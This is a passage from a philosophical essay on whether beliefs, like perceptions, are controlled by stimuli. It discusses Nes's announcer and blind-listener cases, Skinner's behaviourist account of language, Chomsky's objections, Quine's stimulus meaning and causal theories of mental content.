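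According to Nes, Phillips instead regards demonstrative thoughts as partly perceptual, because of their demonstrative elements, and partly cognitive, because of their descriptive concepts. Nes points out that a purely demonstrative thought would then be purely perceptual. Phillips could accept this, but it would put the border between perception and cognition in an odd place. The driver who thinks "that is thus" can also think "that is not thus", and the second thought contains a negation, which is hard to find in anything one sees. Phillips would presumably have to say that the first thought is purely perceptual and the second partly cognitive.

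### The announcer

Nes's second case is a radio announcer who describes a football match as it happens. He quotes a careers guide's description of such announcers as "the eyes of the listeners". Light from the pitch reaches the announcer's eyes and causes her to say that Silva has the ball, then new light causes her to say that Silva has passed it, and so on. Stimuli therefore control her reports, as they are supposed to, given her job. That function comes from a social institution, which sets the task her skill serves.

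Suppose a match commentator gets sand in her eyes and, to hide this, uses what she knows about the teams to guess what is happening. Even if all her guesses are correct, her listeners could complain that they had not really been following the match. Nes concludes that her reports are supposed to be true and also to be responses to what strikes her eyes.

Real announcers also read out advertisements and recite statistics, so Nes limits the case to "pure" announcing, in which the announcer reports only visible events, at the time she sees them. A station could also require her to ignore crowd noise, perhaps because sounds in the stadium are often misleading. Her skill would then have the function of being controlled by light in particular, and so would meet both Phillips's broad criterion and his narrower one for the individual senses.

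Nes classes announcing as cognitive because it draws on concepts, language and general intelligence. He cites a 1999 experiment against the suggestion that talking isn't thinking. The experiment used reasoning tasks that had nothing to do with language. People did worse if they had to repeat a stream of speech at the same time, but an equally demanding task without words had much less effect, which suggests they needed words to think the problem through.

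Critics can object that the announcer's only function is to be accurate, or perhaps to be reliable and to know what she is talking about. Nes answers with an announcer who is going blind and bribes the players to follow her detailed instructions. She knows what will happen, and her reports are true and reliable, but she isn't doing her job. A critic could add that the reports must express knowledge gained by watching the match. But then a stimulus must cause a state of knowledge, which must cause a report. If whatever causes the knowledge thereby causes the report, the critic has described a function of being stimulus-controlled, or something very close to one. In case that is not close enough, Nes adds that a contract could require the announcer to respond to what strikes her own eyes. This clause would stop her from repeating a colleague's commentary, and it would be easier to understand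 than a clause about a special kind of knowledge.

A different objection is that announcing is a job, not a psychological kind, so a theory of the mind need not classify it. Phillips himself requires only that the members of a kind share distinctive properties that support explanations and predictions. Nes thinks skills meet this requirement. Psychologists have studied telegraphy, flying, batting and the haka, and the research on flying contributed to aviation safety. The social origin of announcing doesn't matter either. Someone could invent it alone by describing events aloud to help her remember them, and psychologists study jealousy even though it is a social phenomenon.

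One objection is that announcing may be only a bundle of perceptual processes, cognitive processes and processes that move the mouth, none of which is both cognitive and supposed to follow stimuli. Nes replies that seeing a shape is also made up of smaller processes, such as detecting edges, and that a skill is more than a bundle because it coordinates and times its parts. This defends the unity of the skill, but it doesn't show that any of the announcer's *thoughts*, as opposed to her reports, has the function of following a stimulus. The argument about knowledge extends that function to her thoughts. If she is supposed to speak from knowledge that she continually updates by watching, then her states of knowledge are supposed to follow the light too.

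A further objection starts from Beck's helmet. The wearer's belief about Omaha depends on a stimulus, but beliefs in general do not have to, and neither do assertions. It may therefore seem an accident that the announcer's assertions are supposed to. Nes points out that the same is true of perceptions if we describe them broadly enough, as mental states, since mental states need not follow stimuli. Perceptions necessarily have the function of following a stimulus only when we classify them by the process that produces them, and announcements classified that way necessarily have it too. If the announcer's managers gave her scripts for future matches and assured her that they would prove accurate, she could protest that reading them out was a different job, but she could not say that if they only asked her to change her accent.

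This reply helps Nes, but it also creates a problem for Beck's answer to the helmet case, which is that other people hold the same belief without a helmet. If we may classify states by the process that produces them, then "belief produced by a helmet designed to keep it dependent on signals" is a type, and every occurrence of it has the function of being stimulus-dependent. To keep his answer, Beck needs a reason to classify the belief by its content but perceptions by their source.

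Critics might also object that light controls announcing too loosely, because the announcer may mention a player who is briefly hidden behind another, although no light from him reaches her. But defenders of stimulus control already have to allow for cases where people see a partly hidden object as whole. Nes adds that an announcer who described hidden events at length would no longer be doing pure announcing.

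Beck's more promising defence is his claim that judgments need a stimulus to begin but not to continue, since the announcer can shut her eyes and go on judging that Silva has the ball. Phillips cannot use that claim, so the announcer is a direct counterexample to his view but not to Beck's. Beck needs the distinction between beginning and continuing even more under his newer account, which would otherwise imply that the capacity to describe a football match belongs to perception.

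A small change to the job may close this gap. Suppose a lookout's task is to judge that a road is clear for exactly as long as she can see that it is. If she shuts her eyes and keeps the judgment, she has failed at her task, even if the road stays clear. Her judgment is supposed to depend on present light both to begin and to continue. Beck could still say that this requirement belongs to the lookout's job and not to the judgment, but that repeats the objection about accidental functions.

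### The listener who pictures the match

Nes's third case concerns Theodore, who has recently gone blind and misses watching football. He is good at picturing things and finds following a match in words alone boring. So he designs a system in which an announcer describes the match and a listener deliberately pictures it, updating the picture with each new report. Nes calls the listener's part *announcement-driven visualizing*. The sound of each report causes the next image, and the function comes from Theodore's design. Theodore thinks following a match means representing events as happening now *because* they are happening now. If the broadcast cut out and he went on picturing a plausible match, the process would no longer be doing what he designed it to do.

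Nes's argument requires only that this process be possible, and he doesn't claim that ordinary radio listeners engage in it. Images that come to someone unbidden as she overhears a commentary are not part of such a process. The argument also doesn't depend on the view that functions come from design. Some philosophers take a thing's function to be its contribution to what a larger system can do, and others take it to be its contribution to its user's goals. Theodore's visualizing has the function on those views too.

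Someone who accepts that thoughts can function to follow stimuli might still define perception as requiring both that function and a perception-like format. The first two cases leave this reply open, since the announcer's reports, for example, are verbal and would fail the format condition. Theodore's case blocks it, because his images seem to meet both conditions. Mental imagery plausibly has the same format as vision, yet Beck and Phillips set out to exclude deliberate imagery from perception.

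Comparing Theodore with blind people who use sensory substitution devices does not show that he perceives the match. These devices turn the picture from a camera into sounds or into touches on the back or tongue. Beginners notice the touches and work out what they indicate. After long training, some users report that they no longer feel the touches and are instead automatically aware of objects at a distance. Many researchers hold that these users perceive the objects, but Nes notes that Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray think even expert use is more like reading a text. If they are right, the comparison gives no reason to say that Theodore perceives the match. If they are wrong, expert users perceive because nothing like reading is involved, whereas Theodore has to understand sentences, form beliefs about what the announcer means and choose to produce images.

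Theodore's images contain more than the reports do, so it may also seem that the reports cannot control them. The announcer never mentions that the pitch is green, but Theodore pictures it as green. Nes replies that Theodore's belief about pitches is a background condition, like the air that a music box needs to sound. The comparison is imperfect, because air makes no difference to which tone comes next, whereas the belief affects what he pictures. The belief is more like the tuning of the comb. A comb tuned higher raises every tone, but the pegs still determine the order of the tune. Similarly, the belief makes the pitch green in every image, but the reports determine what happens on it. Vision depends on background assumptions too. For example, the assumption that light comes from above helps determine whether a shaded patch looks like a bump or a hollow.

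Phillips's criterion requires control by stimuli that the represented things produce, so he might object that the players do not produce the sounds that reach Theodore. Nes counts the sounds as indirect effects of the match. An indirect route cannot be enough to disqualify the case, since we still hear a caller whose voice reaches us through a loudspeaker. The important difference seems to be that Theodore's route passes through the announcer's beliefs and his own understanding of her words. That understanding also explains why sounds give him images of players. Knowing which sound caused which image would not tell us what the images were about unless we also knew what the words meant.

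### What the rest of the mind can contribute

If all three processes have the function of following stimuli, something else must make them cognitive. One suggestion is that a mental state the person is aware of comes between the stimulus and the result, but this can also happen when one perception causes another. In the three processes, the woman on the telephone hears the noise before she thinks about it, the announcer believes that Silva has the ball before she says so, and Theodore understands each report before he pictures the scene. In perception, seeing that one shape overlaps a second can cause you to see the first as nearer, and seeing how two dots move can cause you to see one as chasing the other. The first perception in such a pair is often conscious and available for reasoning, so an intermediate state of this kind does not make the result a thought.

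Nes looks instead at what the process can draw on. A process is *isotropic* if in principle it has access to any of a person's beliefs, desires and intentions in the course of its normal operation. Jerry Fodor, from whom the term comes, argued that forming beliefs is isotropic, since what you know about botany might turn out to bear on astronomy. On Nes's proposal, a process is perceptual only if it meets two conditions:

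- It has the function that Phillips's criterion requires.
- If a state available to the person's reasoning and action comes between the stimulus and the result, the steps that lead to and from that state are *modular*, which means at least that they are not isotropic.

Seeing the chase can meet the second condition, because the step from seeing the dots move to seeing one chase the other does not draw on everything the viewer believes. The driver's thought "that is thus" does not meet it. If she believes that a red light would have stopped the traffic, and the traffic is moving, she may conclude that the lamp only looks red. Any number of other beliefs could lead her to the same conclusion. On most occasions she may judge the lamp's colour without using any of her other beliefs, but the process is still isotropic because it could use any of them.

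The announcer forms beliefs about the match, so her process fails the condition in the same way. Theodore's process also fails because he has to understand speech, and how he understands it can depend on his other beliefs. In "A policeman arrested John yesterday; he had just taken a bribe", whether you take "he" to be John or the policeman may depend on what you believe about corruption in the local force. Deliberate imagery is just as open to the influence of beliefs. If Theodore believed that artificial turf was turquoise and that the match was being played on it, he would probably picture a turquoise pitch.

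In Nes's phrase, a thought is "what the agent makes of what her senses put to her", while a perception is the work of the senses. The requirement on perception is weak enough to allow some beliefs to affect how things look, because a process can be open to some beliefs without being open to all. Nes is tempted to think that his two conditions are sufficient for perception as well as necessary, but he does not claim to have shown it. He also presents his examples of isotropy as reasons to find it plausible, not as a full defence.

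### Seeing a dog as a dog

Routine categorization is a good test of this dividing line because it is fast, seems to use concepts and happens constantly. *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts* (Berger and Rosenthal, published online in 2025) proposes that people perceive colours and shapes through mental qualities alone, but perceive something as a dog through mental qualities together with conceptual content. On this view, applying the concept DOG can be part of perceiving. Nes's criterion allows this, since he leaves open whether perception is partly conceptual.

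If a film director tells you that every dog on the set is a robot, the thing trotting towards you will still look like a dog, but you will no longer believe that it is one. Sorting it as a dog by its appearance therefore seems to be a different process from accepting that it is one. If the sorting draws only on a limited store of information about how things look, it can be perceptual by Nes's standard, while the accepting is cognitive.

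Poor light makes the sorting harder to classify. A grey shape at dusk may look like a sheepdog on a farm and like a wolf in a forest where you know there are wolves. Your knowledge of where you are seems to affect the sorting itself. That would not make the sorting isotropic, because a process can use that knowledge without having access to most of your other beliefs. But it is hard to establish how far the access extends, because isotropy concerns what *could* influence a process, and an experiment can test only a few beliefs at a time. Even if the director's remark doesn't change how the animal looks, some other belief might.

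Nes sees no reason why isotropy couldn't be a matter of degree, but he leaves open whether this would improve his criterion. A graded version would suit categorization, since sorting animals with the help of what you know about the place draws on more information than detecting an edge, but much less than reaching a verdict as a juror. The drawback is that perception would no longer end at a definite point.

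The classification affects how many thoughts the weakest thesis covers. If recognizing a dog counts as thinking, a large share of people's daily thoughts may have the job of following present stimuli. If it counts as perceiving, the thesis doesn't cover those cases. Even so, if Berger and Rosenthal are right, people regularly apply concepts while perceiving, and the use of a concept is not evidence that a state is free from momentary control.

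### How far the cases reach

Nes's cases support the weakest thesis well, but only for a limited class of thoughts. The most important are demonstrative thoughts, because their function seems to come from the kind of thought they are. Anyone who thinks "that noise is crackling" about something she hears needs a noise to think about, whatever her job. The announcer's function comes from her job, and Theodore's comes from a design. These functions are real, and if we discounted them, we would also have to discount the functions that designers might give to robots' perceptual systems. But they apply only within the practice that creates them. When the announcer is off duty, she can believe that Silva has the ball because a friend phoned to tell her, without any malfunction.

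Such functions are also easy to create. An employer could require an employee to think of her grandmother whenever a bell rings. Her thoughts would then be supposed to follow the bell, but that would be a fact about her job and would tell us almost nothing about thought in general.

All the thoughts in this class concern what is happening now. By contrast, the belief that tomorrow's meeting is at three is supposed to outlast the message that caused it, and it would be malfunctioning if it vanished when the screen went dark. Anyone who wants to explain such beliefs by extrinsic control therefore has to appeal to historical control, and the examples of the announcer and the listener don't support that appeal.

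The present stimulus also explains little about the content of these thoughts. In a demonstrative thought, it helps to determine which noise the thought is about, but it does not explain how the thinker came to have the concept of crackling. The light that reaches the announcer explains why she said that Silva had the ball rather than that Silva had lost it, but not why her words are about Silva or a ball.

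## The behaviourist account of thought and speech, and Chomsky's objection

The radio announcer follows present stimuli because her job requires it, but behaviourists wanted to explain everything people say, and eventually what they think, by present and past stimuli. *Behaviourism* is the view that psychology should explain what people and animals do by what happens to them, without appeal to beliefs, intentions or other inner states. The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave its fullest account of language in *Verbal Behavior* (1957), where he applied to speech the concepts he had developed in experiments on rats and pigeons. Two years later the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in a long review that the attempt had failed.

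### How an object comes to control a word

A hungry rat in a box with a bar that releases food will soon press the bar, and will then press it more often. The food is a *reinforcer*, meaning that it strengthens the response it follows. If the bar works only while a light flashes, the rat comes to press it only then. The light is now a *discriminative stimulus*, which marks when the response is reinforced. It makes pressing more likely, but doesn't force it the way a puff of air forces a blink. Skinner calls the probability of a response its *strength*.

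Skinner explains words by the same relation between stimulus, response and reinforcement. His main concept is the *tact*, a verbal response evoked or strengthened by an object, an event or a property of either. Athabasca University's *Concept Definition* gives the example of a young child who says "circle" while looking at a balloon. His father says "Yes, you're right", and the child becomes more likely to say the same thing in similar conditions. If the child had said "circle" because he heard his father say "balloon", the response would not have been a tact, because a word rather than an object would have controlled it. Skinner classes requests such as "pass the salt" separately, as *mands*, which he holds depend on what the speaker lacks.

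Suppose a father uses these principles to teach his daughter the word "red". He holds up a red ball and says "red", she repeats the word, and he praises her. Then he holds up the ball in silence. If she says "red" he praises her again, but if she says it to a green ball he doesn't. The ball's shape might still control her response as much as its colour, so he goes on to red socks, red cups and blue balls. Redness now distinguishes the occasions for praise from the others, and it comes to control her use of the word.

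A week later she sees her first fire engine and says "red". Skinner calls this *generic extension*, and his own example is a speaker who calls a new kind of chair a chair. He denies that the speaker has to notice a similarity and then express it: "The response simply occurs because of the similarity." The girl's remark is under momentary control, because she wouldn't have made it if the engine had been green. It is also under historical control, because on Skinner's account past stimuli give present stimuli their power over what we say. A child who had grown up in Paris would have said "rouge".

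Skinner usually uses "stimulus" to mean the distal object or one of its properties, such as the engine or its colour, and not the light on the girl's retina. This makes his account look like a theory of what words are about, and he offers it as a replacement for the traditional notion of reference. He holds that, for the speaker, reference is only the probability of a certain response in the presence of a stimulus with certain properties. That is close to the strongest version of the thesis, on which control explains content.

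The account also has to allow for mistakes. If the girl calls an orange traffic cone "red", the cone has controlled her response just as the engine did. Skinner can say that she is wrong because the cone lacks the property that the people around her require before they approve the response. So what controls a response may not be what makes it correct. Skinner describes a child who had learned to say "my foot's asleep" when his foot was partly immobile. Other people went by the immobility, but the child also felt pinpricks, and when he first drank soda water he said that it tasted "like my foot's asleep". The community's practice can settle what a word applies to only if we can say which property the community is responding to, and that raises the same problem again.

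At bedtime the father asks what colour the fire engine was, and the girl says "red". Nothing red is in view. Part of the explanation may be that the words of the question prompt the answer, since people often say "red" and "fire engine" together. But suppose the engine was yellow, nobody mentioned its colour at the time, and she correctly says "yellow". Then the engine she saw that afternoon must be part of the explanation. Skinner says something similar about an envoy who observes events in a foreign country and reports them when he gets home. He calls this "remote stimulus control".

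Skinner treats our belief in what someone tells us as a function of, or identical with, our tendency to act on the words. The message about tomorrow's meeting, for example, would give its reader a tendency to set off in time. She can keep this tendency in a dark room, just as sugar remains soluble while it is dry. But which tendency she acquires depends on her other states. If she wants to avoid her colleagues, the same message will make her more likely to stay at home. Chomsky (1959) makes this point in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* about the sentence "The telephone is out of order". A listener may respond with rage or pleasure, and may repair the telephone, throw it out or try to use it to see whether the sentence is true, so no single behaviour goes with accepting the sentence.

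### Pigeons that sort photographs

Generic extension is hard to demonstrate in a child because nobody has a full record of what she has seen and which of her words earned approval. Experimenters can keep such a record for a pigeon. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key only when they saw photographs with people in them. *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976) later reported that the birds learned quickly and also responded differently to new photographs depending on whether they showed people. Other researchers found that pigeons could tell apart two pictures that were identical except that one contained a human form, so the birds were not simply relying on typical backgrounds.

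The 1976 follow-up used eleven pigeons in three experiments. Four birds had to detect trees, and the others had to detect either water or one particular woman, whom a photographer had followed from time to time for about a year. Each session had 80 slides, about half of which contained the target. Pecking at those slides produced food at irregular intervals, while pecking at the others produced no food and could keep the slide on the screen longer. The photographs varied widely. The pictures of water ranged from an aerial view of the Atlantic to small puddles, and the pictures without trees included a vine on a cement wall and some celery.

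After about 75 sessions the experimenters ran ten in which every picture was new. They measured success by the probability that a bird would peck faster at a picture with the target than at one without it, so a score of 0.5 meant that the bird could not tell them apart and 1 meant that it always could. The average of the birds' median scores was 0.853 for trees, 0.790 for water and 0.790 for the woman. Chance could not plausibly explain the results in 103 of the 108 sessions with usable data. The scores don't show that trees are easier to recognise than water, because some sets of photographs may have been harder than others.

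Many photographs appeared in more than one experiment, often containing the target in one but not in another. A bird trained on water could therefore peck at a photograph that a bird trained on trees would not. Nobody could predict the response from the photograph's physical properties without also knowing the bird's history. Given that history, Herrnstein and colleagues could decide in advance which pictures the bird should peck at. This is good evidence that training can give a whole category control over behaviour, including members the animal has never seen.

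It is less clear what the birds were responding to. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think that pigeons probably reduce such a category to a few visual features or dimensions. If so, a bird might sort trees by texture and outline without representing anything as a tree, and it would make errors when a tree lacked those features or something else had them. Even a bird that did represent trees might not have beliefs about them. A belief that there is a tree behind the barn persists when the tree is out of sight and can serve many purposes, such as finding shade or giving directions. The experiments tested one response to a picture that was still on the screen.

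### Matches that nobody taught

In 1971 the psychologist Murray Sidman used a different kind of experiment to study responses that training had never rewarded. He worked with a seventeen-year-old boy with severe intellectual disabilities who could not read. The boy could already match twenty spoken words to pictures and name the pictures aloud. Sidman taught him to match the spoken words to printed ones. Afterwards the boy could match the printed words to the pictures and read the words aloud, although nobody had taught him to do either.

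The spoken word, the printed word and the picture had become interchangeable for him. Sidman later called this *stimulus equivalence* and defined it with three conditions from mathematics. Each item must match itself, a match from A to B must also hold from B to A, and matches from A to B and from B to C must yield a match from A to C. If a subject is trained on only some of these relations and produces the rest, direct reinforcement of each response cannot fully explain the result. Past stimuli still matter, since the boy would have matched the print to different pictures if Sidman had paired it with different sounds. But something in the boy also allowed him to gain several abilities from one set of lessons. He may have said each printed word to himself and then used what he already knew about the sound.

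This brings stimulus control closer to thought, because it shows how a stimulus can affect what a person does with items that never appeared together. But an account of belief also has to explain how we combine words or concepts to say something about a thing, and learning which items go together doesn't seem to be enough for that. Sidman's second condition requires equivalence to hold in both directions, but beliefs often don't. Someone who believes that whales are mammals doesn't thereby believe that mammals are whales. A person could also match the printed word "whale" to a picture of a whale without believing anything about whales.

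### Sentences that need a stimulus and sentences that don't

The philosopher W. V. Quine, who knew Skinner at Harvard, gave the idea of control by present stimulation a more exact form in *Word and Object* (1960). A sentence's *affirmative stimulus meaning*, for a speaker at a given time, is the set of stimulations that would make her assent to the sentence if someone put it to her as a question. Its *negative stimulus meaning* is the set that would make her dissent, and the two sets together are its *stimulus meaning*. A stimulation here is a short pattern of activity at the sense organs, so Quine's stimuli are proximal, whereas Skinner's are usually distal.

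When a speaker looking at a lamp is asked "Red?", the stimulations that prompt assent include long-wavelength light in the relevant part of her visual field, and those that prompt dissent include green light. Quine calls "Red" an *occasion sentence* because the speaker will assent or dissent only after a suitable stimulation. It is also an *observation sentence*, because her answer depends very little on background knowledge and other speakers would give the same one. "He's a bachelor" is an occasion sentence but not an observation sentence, because two people who see the same man may answer differently if only one of them knows that he is married.

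A speaker can repeat her earlier verdict on a *standing sentence* without any new stimulation to prompt it. One of Quine's examples is "There have been black dogs". Most adults would assent to it whether they were looking at a dog, a lamp or a blank wall. They would also assent to "two and two are four" in each case. The two sentences therefore have the same stimulus meaning for them, so present stimulation can't explain why one is about dogs and the other about numbers.

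"The meeting is tomorrow at three" becomes a standing sentence for the woman in bed once she has read the message. Quine recognized that standing sentences differ from occasion sentences in degree, because a sentence may need a fresh stimulation every second, every day or only once in a lifetime. On his view, standing sentences relate to experience largely through other sentences that a person accepts. The distinction closely matches the one between seeing and believing, and Quine drew it although he was sympathetic to behaviourism.

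Quine also thought that stimulus meaning leaves open what some words refer to, even in observation sentences. He imagined a linguist who finds that speakers of an unknown language assent to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. The linguist would naturally translate it as "Rabbit". But whenever speakers see a rabbit, they also see attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so their pattern of assent also fits the translations "Attached rabbit parts" and "Rabbit stage". Quine concluded that no further fact settles which translation is right. Philosophers who think there is such a fact have to look beyond how present stimuli control assent. It is therefore doubtful that stimulus control explains content, even where that control is strongest.

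### Paintings and absent presidents

Chomsky's best-known objection starts from a case where the stimulus is present. Skinner had said that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to extremely subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky points out that the person might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, that it was hanging too low or that she had never seen it before. She might also have asked whether her companion remembered their camping trip. Skinner could explain each remark by naming a different property of the painting. Likewise, on this account, if we look at a red chair and say "red", the stimulus is its redness, and if we say "chair", the stimulus is whatever makes it a chair.

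An explanation of this sort always succeeds, because we can find a property to match any remark. We learn what the stimulus was only when we hear the response, so we can't use it to predict the response. In the rat's box, by contrast, the experimenter can see whether the light is flashing before the rat does anything. Chomsky concludes that talk of stimulus control in ordinary life is a disguised way of talking about what the speaker notices, believes and wants.

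Chomsky presents his objection as a dilemma about definitions. If a stimulus is anything that reaches the senses and a response is anything the animal does, nobody has shown that laws relate stimuli to responses. If events count as stimuli and responses only when a law relates them, behaviour is lawful by definition, but most of what people do is no longer behaviour in this sense. He accuses Skinner of using the narrow definitions to make his account look scientific and the broad ones to make it look comprehensive.

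The second part of the objection concerns absent things. Skinner says that a proper noun is a response under the control of a specific person or thing. Chomsky replies that he has often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever being in the presence of either. If stimulus control means that the presence of a thing makes its name more likely, the account is also wrong about people we do meet, since a person's presence rarely makes us say his full name. The envoy's "remote stimulus control" doesn't help, because the events abroad no longer reach his senses when he reports them. Chomsky suspects that "control" has become just another word for "refer".

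Chomsky also argues that Skinner confuses what a term means with what it applies to, a distinction philosophers had already drawn. Suppose that all vertebrates have hearts and no other creatures do. The terms "vertebrate" and "creature with a heart" then apply to the same animals, but they differ in meaning, because having a spine and having a heart are different properties. Since every animal that falls under one term also falls under the other, this can't explain why an animal evokes one term rather than the other. Skinner could say that different properties of the animal control the two terms. But according to Chomsky, we can tell which property is in control only if we already know which term the speaker used and what it means.

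Chomsky's review also objects that learning can occur without any obvious reward. Rats that have explored a maze without reward make markedly fewer errors when food appears than rats that have not explored it. A person can learn a fact from a book read out of boredom. Skinner often says that such behaviour reinforces itself, but Chomsky thinks this only means that the person likes doing it. He also points out that people understand the new sentences they come across whenever they open a newspaper, and notice misprints in them, although the sentences may have no simple physical resemblance to any they have met before. Saying that readers generalize from earlier stimuli names this ability but does not explain it.

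### MacCorquodale's reply

Skinner did not answer the review. In a 1971 lecture, reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's edition of *Verbal Behavior*, he said that he had no doubt shirked a responsibility, and that he was glad Kenneth MacCorquodale had now supplied an answer. In *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, MacCorquodale (1970) argued that Skinner's claim that the laws found in the laboratory also govern speech was a hypothesis, and that its terms kept the meanings experiments had given them. He thought that observers outside the laboratory usually can't predict what a speaker will say because they don't know which stimuli are at work or what she has been through, not because nothing controls her. He also complained that some of Chomsky's arguments, such as those against the view that learning requires the reduction of a drive like hunger, were aimed at other behaviourists.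 Chomsky had himself noted that Skinner rejected that view.

MacCorquodale stressed that several causes act on a remark together. The introduction to the 2020 edition of Skinner's book gives the example of someone ordering coffee in a restaurant. The smell of coffee, the word on the menu, the waitress's question and another customer's order may all contribute to what he says. Weak influences can also add up. Together, the hints "president", "Virginia", "false teeth" and "cherry tree" will probably make an American say "George Washington", although each hint alone probably wouldn't.

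This is a reasonable answer to part of the objection about the painting. Suppose the person is asked in an art history exam which school the painting belongs to. We can predict that she will say "Dutch" in front of a Vermeer, and we can test for control by replacing the Vermeer with a Japanese print. If her answer changes with the painting, the painting controls it, and we didn't need her answer to find out what the stimulus was. The pigeon experiments meet the same standard. So Chomsky is wrong if he means that nobody could ever identify the stimulus independently, but he allows for exceptions in "highly artificial cases", and an exam is fairly artificial.

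The reply is less convincing for ordinary conversation. The candidate's answer in the exam is predictable because she understands the question and wants to pass. If she thinks the examiner is joking, she may respond to the same sounds and the same painting with a different remark. A behaviourist could count this belief among the causes and explain it by earlier stimuli. But he would then have only the hypothesis that some present and past stimuli explain the remark, with no way to identify them. That is a respectable research programme, and Chomsky had no proof that it must fail, but it does not yet explain why she said one thing rather than another.

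### Speech that suits the situation

In the preface to the 1967 reprint of his review, Chomsky wrote that he had meant to criticize empiricist ideas about the mind in general, and that he would now be less hesitant about proposing a rationalist alternative. Among the later works he lists there is *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), which takes up a theme from René Descartes. Descartes thought that a machine might utter words when touched, but could never arrange them to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said. Chomsky calls this ability the *creative aspect of language use*, and critics of language models now use the idea too.

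The creative aspect has three parts. Ordinary speech is unbounded, since there is no limit to the new sentences people can produce and understand. It is free of control by identifiable stimuli, whether external or internal, such as hunger. Yet it is also appropriate to the situation, unlike random talk. Chomsky admits he can't say exactly what appropriateness is, but he thinks we recognize it easily. The remark about the wallpaper and the question about the camping trip could both be appropriate in front of the painting, and other people would understand why the speaker said either one. He thinks a situation may incline someone to speak in a certain way without compelling her to.

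One difficulty is that appropriateness seems to require some dependence on stimuli. If the painting had shown a battle instead of a campsite, her question about the camping trip would have been odd, and she probably would not have asked it. On the account of causation Stegmann adopts, the painting is therefore among the causes of what she says. Chomsky can accept this and still deny that the painting controls her remarks the way pegs control the tones of a music box, because it makes some remarks more suitable than others but does not determine which suitable remark she makes.

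Another difficulty is that failing to find a controlling stimulus does not show that speech is free from stimulus control, since a sufficiently detailed history might explain the choice of remark. The claim is stronger as a challenge to behaviourists. There is no known way to specify the relevant stimuli for open conversation, and behaviourists have to explain why anyone should expect to find such a way.

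It is also a claim about speaking, which people can decide to do. The woman may see at once that the painting is Dutch and choose to talk about the wallpaper. Being able to choose what she says doesn't let her choose what she believes, just as the offer of $100 did not enable anyone to believe that she was standing on her desk. At most, the creative aspect of language use shows that present stimuli don't determine which of her thoughts she expresses. If silent thinking resembles conversation, present stimuli may not determine which thoughts come to mind either. Both points concern when a thought occurs or is expressed, so the content of her belief that the painting is Dutch could still depend on the painting and on the other paintings she has seen.

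### Which objections outlive behaviourism

One can explain beliefs by stimuli without holding that learning always requires reinforcement or that a belief is a tendency to respond. The rats in the maze and the person who learns by reading out of boredom are problems for Skinner, but not for someone who thinks that people store information from what they see and hear whether or not they are rewarded for it. Nor does one have to ignore the learner's internal structure.

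Chomsky's own view of language learning leaves room for historical control. He suggests that the brain may have evolved to produce the rules of English when it receives English sentences and the rules of Chinese when it receives Chinese ones. If so, changing the sentences a child heard would change the grammar she ended up with, even though most of the process would happen inside her and no single sentence need match a single rule. He also says that anyone who studies the causes of behaviour is looking for a function that gives the response in terms of the history of inputs, but he disputes how simple that function is.

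The problem about Moscow refutes any theory on which a thought about a city requires present stimulation from the city. Theories that appeal to historical control avoid this problem, since newspapers and maps did reach Chomsky's senses and gave him beliefs about Moscow. But, as with the announcer's reports about Silva, these stimuli could explain why he believes one thing about Moscow rather than another without explaining why his belief is about Moscow at all. The example of the vertebrates raises the same problem for thoughts about present things, because any theory of content has to distinguish thoughts that apply to exactly the same animals.

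The objection about the painting also has a version that doesn't depend on behaviourism. We can often specify the stimuli for perception in physical terms, such as the wavelength of the light from a lamp. This is much harder for belief. A text message, a telephone call and a nod from a colleague could each convince a woman that a meeting is at three. The light and sounds involved share no interesting physical property. We group them together because she takes each of them to mean that the meeting is at three. A theorist who says that stimuli of this kind control her belief has used the belief's content to pick them out, and so can't use them, described that way, to explain that content.

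## The argument that belief is controlled by the world as perception is

After behaviourism, some philosophers still thought that outside things control thought, but they took beliefs to be inner states rather than tendencies to respond. They asked what makes such a state about cows, for example, rather than about horses or nothing at all. A reader's comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* traces their project to Quine's stimulus meaning and to Skinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that these philosophers want an answer that doesn't use the notions of meaning or aboutness, because using them would assume what the answer is supposed to explain.

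Their theories suggest an argument that beliefs get their content in the way perceptions do:

1. A perception has content because the system that produces it has the function of being controlled by the thing that the perception represents.
2. The systems that produce beliefs also have the function of being controlled by the world, through learning and revision.
3. People cannot believe things at will.
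4. Therefore, beliefs have content in the same way as perceptions.

The argument combines claims that different philosophers have made separately, and none of them need accept all of it. The first two premises draw mainly on Fred Dretske, and on Karen Neander for perception. Jerry Fodor explains content by a kind of control that involves no functions. The third premise comes from Bernard Williams and William Alston, who were writing about the will, not content.

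Premise 1 goes further than Beck and Phillips do, because it explains why perceptions represent things. It is also about control by the thing that the state represents, whereas premise 2 mentions only "the world". For the conclusion to follow, beliefs must have the function of being controlled by what *they* represent. The belief that tomorrow's meeting is at three would then have to be controlled by tomorrow's meeting.

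### What beliefs are supposed to follow

The second premise is about what belief-forming systems are supposed to do, so people who keep a belief despite decisive evidence against it are not counterexamples. The philosopher Tamar Gendler describes a man who trembles in a cage high above the ground, although he has convincing evidence that he is safe. She argues that his trembling doesn't come from a belief that he is in danger, because beliefs change when the evidence changes. Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, objects that she has moved from the plausible claim that beliefs *should* change in this way to the much less plausible claim that they do.

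Byrne also says that a true belief can be defective, for instance if the believer got it by reading tea leaves. The tea-leaf reader's belief is defective because the leaves have nothing to do with her future, even though their pattern controls what she believes about it as closely as a lamp controls what a driver sees. If the leaves had fallen differently, she would have believed something else. The example seems to support the premise that beliefs are supposed to be right as a result of responding to something, but it also shows that they are not supposed to follow just any stimuli. To say which stimuli a belief should follow, we seem to need to know what it is about.

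Byrne argues that all perception involves belief, even in lizards and bees. If he is right, a woman who looks at a clock already has a belief controlled by the light now reaching her eyes. That would support the argument in the case of beliefs about what is in view, but not beliefs she still has in the dark.

### A horse on a dark night

Suppose a woman crossing a field on a dark night sees a horse by the gate and believes it is a cow. Let C be the state her brain goes into whenever she takes something to be a cow. As with the zebra in the mist, if C simply represented whatever causes it, it would mean "cow or horse in the dark", and her belief would be true. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

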